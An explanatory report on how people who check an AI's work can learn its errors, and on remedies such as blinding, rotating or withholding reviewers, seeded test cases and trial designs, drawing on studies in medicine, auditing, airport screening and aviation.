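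Overruling the AI whenever either reviewer objects would mean rejecting some of its correct answers. The control group misjudged about 2% of the samples the AI had labelled correctly, so two such reviewers would together object to about 4% of them. An objection is therefore more useful as a reason to look again than as a final decision.

### Hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer

*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* recommends hiding the first opinion from whoever gives the second. Its example is a computer system that hides the first reader's diagnosis of an X-ray from the second reader. According to the article, a second doctor who doesn't know the first diagnosis will not make errors correlated with the first doctor's.

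But hiding the answer can't undo a wrong threshold that both reviewers have already learned from an AI. With the labels visible, the medical students misjudged 35% of the critical samples, and a pair of them would let through about 123 errors in 1,000. Hiding the labels would reduce that to 68, still far above the 0.1 for a pair who had never used the AI.

### Evidence that exposure can leave errors no more alike

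Using an AI doesn't always make people's mistakes more similar. In the lung-cancer experiment on training with AI (*Tool and Trainer?*, 2025), He, Li and colleagues combined the trainees' diagnoses into simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. They compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if its members' mistakes had been unrelated.

Committees of trainees who never had AI were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 points below that benchmark. Committees of trainees who had AI only during training were right 73.3% of the time, 6.4 points below it. Mistakes therefore overlapped slightly more among the trainees who had used AI.

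A second experiment, with 240 trainees, was more encouraging. Trainees who had AI for their first 15 scans were more accurate on the next 15 without it, and shared fewer errors, than those who never had it.

The measure of shared errors makes this result less clear. For each scan a person got wrong, it counts how many others in the group also got it wrong, and this number falls when a group makes fewer mistakes of any kind. In the first experiment, the group that had AI only during training scored 12% lower on this measure than the control group, but its error rate was also 10% lower. Greater accuracy probably explains part of the fall in the second experiment too.

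Both measures also compare trainees with each other rather than with the AI. The AI misclassified five of the 30 scans. A more direct test of whether trainees could check it independently would be to compare how often trainees with and without past exposure gave the AI's wrong answer on those five.

Professionals can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists underweighted an AI's predictions and did not perform better on average when they saw them. Professionals who do this may be less influenced by the AI's mistakes, but they also lose some of the benefit of its correct answers.

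### When exposed people supply the reference answers

In many fields, people supply the right answers used to measure an AI's accuracy. If those people have picked up the AI's errors, the AI will look more accurate than it is.

In the example with 6,000 cases, the AI's true accuracy is 83.3%. Suppose the people who supply the reference answers make mistakes only on the critical kind of case. If they have not been exposed to the AI, they would agree with 10 of its 1,000 errors, and its measured accuracy would be 83.5%. If they have been exposed, they would agree with 260, and its measured accuracy would be 87.7%. The AI would seem about four points more accurate only because the reference answers were worse.

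A reviewer who judged every critical case correctly would score only 74% against the same reference answers for those cases, because 26% of those answers would be wrong.

Taking the majority answer of several people helps less when they have all been exposed to the AI. A panel of three exposed people would get about 17% of the critical cases wrong, compared with 0.03% for three unexposed people. Adding members would reduce the errors as long as most exposed people judge such cases correctly, but would increase them if most had adopted the AI's error.

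A safer approach is to use outcomes that don't depend on anyone's reading of the case. He and colleagues counted a lung nodule as malignant if laboratory examination after surgery confirmed it, and as benign if it had not changed significantly over three years.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference answers can matter, although the people who supplied its reference answers had not learned from the AI being tested. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, once with an AI and once without. Their accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it when scored against labels from the public database that had also supplied the AI's training labels. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images independently. Against their answers, the students'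 accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

The new panel considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to classify, and the second comparison left these out. The AI had appeared to help most on these images, where seeing its answer raised agreement with the database labels by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 points on the rest. Students may have been learning the database's conventions from the uncertain images rather than getting better at recognising arthritis.

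However, the panel's answers were not necessarily better, since its members often disagreed with each other. The estimates of the AI's benefit differed mostly because the two comparisons included different images. On the 27 images they shared, the two sets of labels gave similar estimates. The study shows that an AI's apparent value can depend on the reference answers, but it does not show which answers were right.

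### A nurse practitioner who learned to predict a model

Exposure can also change the clinicians an AI is compared with. This may have happened in the kidney study *When the Model Trains You* (Kwong et al., 2024; Medical Xpress, 2024). Vicente and Matute describe a group of clinicians, but the hospital's own account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* (SickKids), is about one nurse practitioner, Mandy Rickard.

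Rickard ran a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that can be a sign of an obstruction. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted obstructions from ultrasound images. The model was in a silent trial, so its predictions about real patients were not used in their care. Rickard found that she could anticipate its predictions. Over three years, the share of children she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58%.

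The hospital attributes the change to Rickard's repeated exposure to the model and considers it good. But three years of experience could also have made her more selective. Fewer scans are an improvement only if the children who went without them didn't need them.

Kwong's team calls the change "induced belief revision" and recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to a model during testing, especially where one person provides most of the care. *The silent trial* reports that in the model's first such test in 2020, a separate research team recorded its predictions and the clinical team could not see them. Hiding the predictions is much harder when the same person treats the patients and oversees the model.

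If the model did change Rickard's decisions, a later before-and-after comparison would use a baseline the model had already affected. Suppose the hospital introduced the model into care and referrals fell from 58% to 50%. The comparison would show an effect of eight points and miss any effect the model had already had on the earlier fall from 80% to 58%.

The reference answers could change as well. In the 2020 test, a child counted as having an obstruction if they eventually needed surgery. Clinicians help decide who has surgery, so a model that influenced those decisions would also influence the test of its own accuracy. The reported change was in scans, and there is no evidence that the model influenced decisions about surgery.

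A later trial of the model, listed on Syfrah, leaves the final decision to a second clinician who does not know whether the model changed the first clinician's plan. This keeps the model's current advice from affecting the decision, but the second clinician is fully independent only if they haven't learned what the model tends to advise in such cases.

### Comparing the same person's assisted and unaided cases

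Trials often show people an AI's advice on a random selection of their cases and compare those cases with the rest. This design is efficient because people serve as their own controls, but it assumes that using the AI does not change their unaided decisions.

The medical students' error rate was 35% with the AI and 26% after it. Comparing those two rates would suggest that the AI added nine errors per hundred, but compared with the control group it added 34. A trial that scattered unaided cases among assisted ones would miss 74% of the added errors if its results were similar. This equals the share of added errors that the students kept, because those errors appear in both the assisted and unaided cases and cancel out in the comparison.

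Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that such trials can mislead even without carryover. Reliance on an AI may grow with use, and someone who sees its advice on half of their cases will build up less reliance than someone who sees it on all of them. In one of their models,

chance of agreeing with the AI = q₀ + β_Z Z + β_S S Z

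Here q₀ is the chance of agreeing without advice, Z is 1 when the advice is visible and 0 otherwise, and S is a running average of how often the person has seen advice on earlier cases. The coefficient β_Z measures the immediate effect of advice, and β_S how much that effect grows with exposure. In a long trial that shows advice on a share p of cases, the estimated effect on accuracy differs from the effect of using the AI on every case by

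−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β_S

where μ is the AI's accuracy. With advice on half the cases, an AI that is right five times in six and a β_S of 0.2, the trial would underestimate the AI's benefit by about 7 percentage points. On the cases the AI gets wrong, μ is zero, and the same trial would underestimate its harm by 10 points.

To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects at a given point in time.

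| Effect | One group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Has had AI on every case | Has never had AI |
| Immediate | Is using AI for the first time | Has never had AI |
| Habituation | Has had AI on every case | Is using AI for the first time |
| Skilling | Had AI until now and has just lost it | Has never had AI |

The skilling effect includes both carryover and deskilling. Measuring it separately on cases the AI gets wrong and cases it gets right would help distinguish carryover from deskilling.

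Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four. Researchers randomly assign some people to have AI throughout and some never to have it. Others start without it and gain it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. Researchers compare only people at the same stage of the trial. The proposed estimate of the skilling effect uses only each person's first decision after losing the AI, but the trial continues to follow these people, so it could also show how long carryover lasts.

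The main drawback of this design is that it can require many participants. In simulations with growing reliance, it needed at least 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising each case when β_S was 0.2, and about 3,700 when β_S was 0.05. Assigning people to have AI always or never needs fewer participants but can't measure the other three effects. Colleagues may also influence each other, in which case researchers might have to randomise whole hospitals.

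Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed accounted for how people's behaviour changes with exposure.

A long break between assisted and unaided work may help. Baltay and colleagues left 28 days between their two sessions, randomly assigned which came first, and found no detectable carryover. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study was small and the AI's errors went in both directions almost equally often, so students had no consistent error to copy.

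### Errors that people and models already share

Reviewers who haven't been exposed to an AI are not necessarily independent of it. If people already miss 20% of the cases that an AI gets wrong, two unexposed reviewers would let through 40 of every thousand AI errors, rather than the 0.1 calculated from the tissue task.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that overlap between human and model errors may be common, since their forecasting errors already had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT appeared. The correlation afterwards was −0.28. Each figure is based on only five data points, because the study compared average errors in five subject areas.

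The correlation of 0.87 is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the change between the two correlations is far from significant (p = 0.92). The apparent reversal also depends on one subject, technology, which had 16 questions in the earlier set and eight in the later one. Without that subject, the published averages give correlations of 0.55 before and 0.41 after. The results are therefore weak evidence that people and models shared errors beforehand, and even weaker evidence that they stopped sharing them afterward.

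Another part of the study followed 179 questions on Metaculus, a prediction website, that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the models had no detectable influence once the forecasts' movement towards the truth was accounted for. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

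Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI may not restore independence either. The study's three language models came from different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual formula for averaging correlated estimates is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and were making forecasts, so the correlation could be higher or lower for newer models doing other work.

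### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the risk of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system.

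For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses.

None of these requirements excludes overseers who have already been exposed to the AI. A person could understand that the AI makes mistakes, have full authority to overrule it and still approve its errors because they had come to judge cases the same way. Two people who separately confirm a match could both have learned the same error from the AI. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

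Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

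Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply. Those standards could require evidence that overseers working without the AI's output can still recognise the kinds of error it is known to make.

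## Rotating reviewers and keeping some unexposed

An employer that relies on people to check an AI can give them breaks from it, replace them with colleagues who have never used it, move them to a different AI, or keep some people from seeing the AI's advice at all. A search of preprints found no trial of rotating people who check an AI, so the evidence for any of these arrangements comes from the carryover experiments and from comparisons with other jobs.

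| Arrangement | Copied error | Lost skill | Weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest from the AI | Helps only if the error fades | Helps if people do the task unaided meanwhile | Probably helps for a while |
| Fresh reviewers | Helps until they learn the error too | Helps if they learned the task without AI | Helps until they get used to approving |
| A different AI | Helps if the two systems err differently | No help | May help for a while |
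| A group that never sees the advice | Prevents it | Prevents loss through reliance on the AI | Prevents reliance on the AI, but not boredom |

The EU lets airport security staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time to keep them attentive, although little is known about how their performance changes over a shift, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A short break may restore attention, but there is no particular reason to expect it to undo a rule that someone has learned.

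The effect of moving people between AIs is the hardest to predict. If both systems call 40/60 tissue samples positive, the move will only reinforce the error. If they err in opposite directions, the second might cancel the first's influence, or people might pick up the second system's error instead. The order could matter too. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a test in which one group uses system A and then B, and another uses B and then A, to see whether they end up in the same state. Two systems would be more useful if people who had only used A checked B's output, and vice versa, though this would not catch errors the systems share.

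### How long a rest would have to be

If a copied error faded at a constant rate, the share left after a rest would be

share left = (1/2)^(time away / half-life)

The table applies this to the medical students' 25 extra errors per hundred critical samples. The 11-week half-life roughly matches the result for corrected psychology myths, where 57% of the effect remained after two months.

| Half-life | Share left after four weeks | Extra errors per hundred |
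|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6% | 1.6 |
| 2 weeks | 25% | 6 |
| 11 weeks | 78% | 19 |
| No fading | 100% | 25 |

A month away from the AI could therefore solve the problem or do nothing, depending on how long the errors last, which nobody seems to have measured. The tissue experiments stopped within minutes, and the preprint search turned up no estimate of how quickly a copied diagnostic rule fades.

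Assuming a constant half-life may also be too optimistic. Changes in political opinion seem to fade quickly at first and then leave a small remainder. If a fifth of the copied error never faded and the rest halved every week, a quarter of it would be left after four weeks, and a longer rest would remove little more.

Even if only 6% of the effect is left, one in sixteen of the people who adopted the AI's rule may still apply it in full. If an employer sent everyone back to checking after a month, those people would be among them.

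Even a reviewer who recovers completely during a rest could pick up the error again in one session back at work, since ten wrong labels among 60 were enough to produce it in the tissue task. A rest mainly protects the checks that people make before they next see the AI's advice. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, people's accuracy after using the AI fell despite two-week breaks between sessions, though the AI may not have caused the fall.

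### What rotation uses up

Suppose a hospital has 12 people who can check its AI, none of whom has used it, and each month three who are still unexposed take over the job. After m months, 12 − 3m people remain unexposed, so none are left after four months.

After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the error fades. Each group of three works with the AI for one month and is away for three. If the error had a half-life of one week, almost none of it would remain when they came back. With a half-life of 11 weeks, 44% would remain, or 11 extra errors per hundred critical cases. If the error didn't fade at all, rotation would spread it to the whole staff in four months, whereas keeping the same three people in the job would confine it to them.

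If the hospital holds three people back and rotates the other nine, it will still have three unexposed reviewers however long the rotation runs. The nine get two months away between turns instead of three, and the three who never see the advice miss any benefit from it when it is right.

But if every case needs two reviewers and all 12 people review the same number of cases, the three unexposed reviewers can cover at most half of the cases. At the medical students' error rates, pairs with one unexposed reviewer would miss 2.6 of every thousand AI errors and pairs with none would miss 68, so the average would be about 35. Random pairing would do slightly worse, because it would sometimes put two unexposed reviewers on the same case. Putting an unexposed reviewer on every case would take six of the 12.

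Holding three people back is therefore more useful for measuring the problem than for filtering every case. The hospital could give them a random sample of cases and look for kinds of case on which they keep disagreeing with the AI. It would have to run the AI silently on those cases, as in the trial of the kidney model. It could then give the same cases, again without the advice, to exposed reviewers. If the exposed reviewers made the same mistakes as the AI more often than the three did, that would suggest carryover.

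Exposed reviewers might reveal the AI's error even without this comparison. The medical students still judged 74% of the critical samples correctly after using the AI, so as a group they would have objected often enough for someone to notice a pattern. An unexposed group matters most when nearly everyone has adopted the error, or when a single exposed person makes the final decision.

Keeping reviewers unexposed takes more than denying them access to the AI. In the face experiment, people picked up the AI's error even when they believed its answers came from a person. So reviewers might also learn the error by reading the decisions of colleagues who used the AI. Unexposed reviewers will also leave, and they will get harder to replace as more trainees learn with AI.

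### Test cases with known answers

Employers can also mix cases with known answers into the ordinary work and see who gets them wrong. This can detect carryover only if the cases are the kind the AI misjudges and reviewers judge them without its advice.

About 17 such cases are enough to tell a reviewer with a 26% error rate from one with a 1% rate. Suppose the employer looks more closely at anyone who makes at least two mistakes. The chance that a reviewer with error rate e makes fewer than two is

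(1 − e)^17 + 17e(1 − e)^16

This is 4% when e is 0.26 and 99% when e is 0.01. So the test would miss about one in 24 of the people it should flag and wrongly flag about one in 80 of the others.

Fewer cases would be enough if people either keep the whole error or drop it, which is closer to what the tissue experiments suggest. Someone who had fully adopted the AI's rule would get nearly all of five cases wrong, while someone with a 1% error rate would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of making two mistakes. Testing many people would then matter more than giving each person many cases. If a quarter of exposed people adopt the rule, there is a 42% chance that no one in a group of three exposed reviewers has adopted it, however thoroughly the employer tests them.

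Harder tasks require more cases. If unexposed reviewers got 20% of the critical cases wrong and exposed reviewers got 45% wrong, the gap would still be 25 points, but it would take about 40 cases to keep both kinds of mistake below 5%.

Clearing a reviewer also takes more cases than flagging one. A reviewer who gets all 17 right could still plausibly have an error rate as high as 16%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the employer would need about 59 correct answers in a row. The employer should decide before testing how much remaining error it would accept in a rested reviewer it calls "recovered".

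All this assumes that the employer knows which cases the AI gets wrong. The test is worth running even after the employer has corrected the AI, because correcting the AI doesn't correct the people who learned from it. If the employer doesn't know which cases the AI gets wrong, it has to draw cases at random. If one case in six is critical, it would need to draw about 100 cases to include 17 critical ones, and far more if the error is rarer.

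Airports have used seeded cases for years. Their X-ray machines add images of weapons or bombs to a small share of passengers' bags, record whether the screener notices, and give the screener immediate feedback. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of them were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. An earlier study by another team found such a link in one dataset but not in a second.

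Each screener had to judge about 100 images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is far more than 17 because the airport was comparing people whose abilities differed by degrees, and because the images varied greatly in difficulty. Buser and colleagues say that scores with consequences for an individual should ideally have a reliability above 0.9, which would take nearly 400 images by the formula they use.

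The airport's machines added a threat to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a reviewer would go through almost 600 ordinary cases to see 17 seeded ones, which may take anywhere from a day to a year depending on the job.

The airport scores cover only the threats that screeners find or miss, so they can't distinguish skill at searching from a change in how readily screeners call a bag suspicious. Someone who calls every bag suspicious would get a perfect score. A test for carryover should therefore include equally hard cases that the AI gets right, to tell a copied error from careless checking. It may also be better to give the answers only at the end, since feedback after each case would start to correct the error that the employer is trying to measure. The screeners in the airport study weren't checking an AI's work, because their machines didn't detect explosives automatically.

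### Rotating financial auditors

Auditing has the longest record of compulsory rotation. Regulators fear that a partner who leads the audit of one company for many years will grow too close to it or stop questioning what it reports, but they don't appear to agree on how long it takes for familiarity to wear off. According to *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025), a lead partner in the United States has to step down after five years and stay away for another five. The EU requires three years away after seven, and South Africa requires two after five. Australia first required two years away, then three, and now requires five.

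Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no such limits for people who oversee AI. The only psychological bias the Act names is automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

The evidence that a fresh partner improves an audit is weak. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found little sign of a benefit among US public companies, and no decline in quality over a partner's term. Biswas and colleagues found no change in the year after any of the 1,573 compulsory partner rotations in their Australian data. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, also found no improvement, and limited evidence that serious misstatements became more likely.

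Biswas and colleagues also describe results that favour rotation. In China, auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the outgoing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The outgoing partners may have wanted to leave no mistakes for a successor to find. If so, expecting rotation can make people more careful before it happens. In Australia, before rotation became compulsory, audit quality was lower when partners had stayed with a company for more than seven years. Recent studies can't detect such a decline because the law now stops partners from staying that long.

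A drawback of rotation is that new reviewers are less familiar with the work. US audit partners told interviewers that they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. In Italy, where companies have had to change their whole audit firm since 1975, incoming auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year. Despite the extra hours, *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that the quality of the companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later on.

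The loss seems to be smaller when only one person changes. In the Australian data, audit quality stayed level after a change of partner, but after a change of firm it started lower and then improved. Companies that change firms may differ from others in ways that affect this result. Gipper and colleagues likewise found that the transition was more disruptive when several members of the audit team were new to the client. By this logic, a hospital should replace three of its reviewers at a time rather than all at once.

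The comparison fails because an auditor becomes familiar with a client, which wants a favourable audit and can offer future business. Moving the auditor ends that relationship, but moving a reviewer away from an AI doesn't remove a threshold they have already learned. The drawback of rotating auditors may not apply to reviewers either, since a fresh reviewer from the same department could already know the patients and procedures. They would lack only experience of how the AI goes wrong.

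Audit firms ease rotation by having the new partner shadow the old one beforehand. Shadowing could make rotation less useful for people who check an AI, because a newcomer who spends a month watching an exposed colleague make decisions could learn the AI's error before starting the job.

### Independent double reading of mammograms

In many European breast-screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied 99,013 Dutch examinations in which the second reader couldn't see the first reader's opinion (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 2018). The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also called back 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, between six and seven for each extra cancer found. A hospital that adds an unexposed reviewer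 should therefore expect more false alarms and will need a way to settle disagreements.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with those who couldn't, using data on 1.1 million women in England's screening programme. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that opinion and 33.0% if they could. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, seeing the opinion made practically no difference.

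The effect on patients is less clear. English centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when opinions were hidden and 0.86% when they were visible, a difference that chance could explain. Centres chose which arrangement to use, and they differed in other ways too. Even the first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, called back fewer women at centres that hid opinions. An earlier Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found that screening caught 83% of cancers when opinions were hidden and 76% when they were visible, but that programme had no further reader to settle disagreements.

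Hiding opinions also works only if people don't look at them. UK screening systems let second readers reveal the first reader's opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. An employer that wants some reviewers to stay unexposed to an AI should use software that makes the AI's advice unavailable to them, not just hidden by default.

These studies tested whether it helps to hide another reader's opinion of a case. They did not compare readers who had learned another reader's habits with readers who hadn't. A radiologist's colleagues also make varied mistakes, which are harder for a reader to adopt than an AI's systematic error. Studies of double reading support getting a second judgement, but provide little evidence of how much more it is worth when it comes from an unexposed reader.

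### Scheduled practice without the machine

Airline pilots can lose flying skills because autopilots do most of the flying. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

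These mental skills are closer to what a person needs to check an AI. They were also weaker in pilots who reported more mind-wandering while the automation was on. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that practice may not be enough if people pay no attention the rest of the time.

*Flightpath Management* (2022), the US aviation regulator's guidance to airlines, recommends practices for manual flying. An employer could similarly schedule days on which reviewers work without the AI. This should help preserve their skill, and could reveal any decline before they need that skill to work through an outage or catch an AI error.

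The comparison with pilots doesn't hold for errors that reviewers copied from the AI. A pilot who flies badly by hand can see the aircraft drift off course, and an instructor can point out what they missed. A reviewer working without the AI gets no such feedback unless some cases have known answers and the reviewer finds out what they are.
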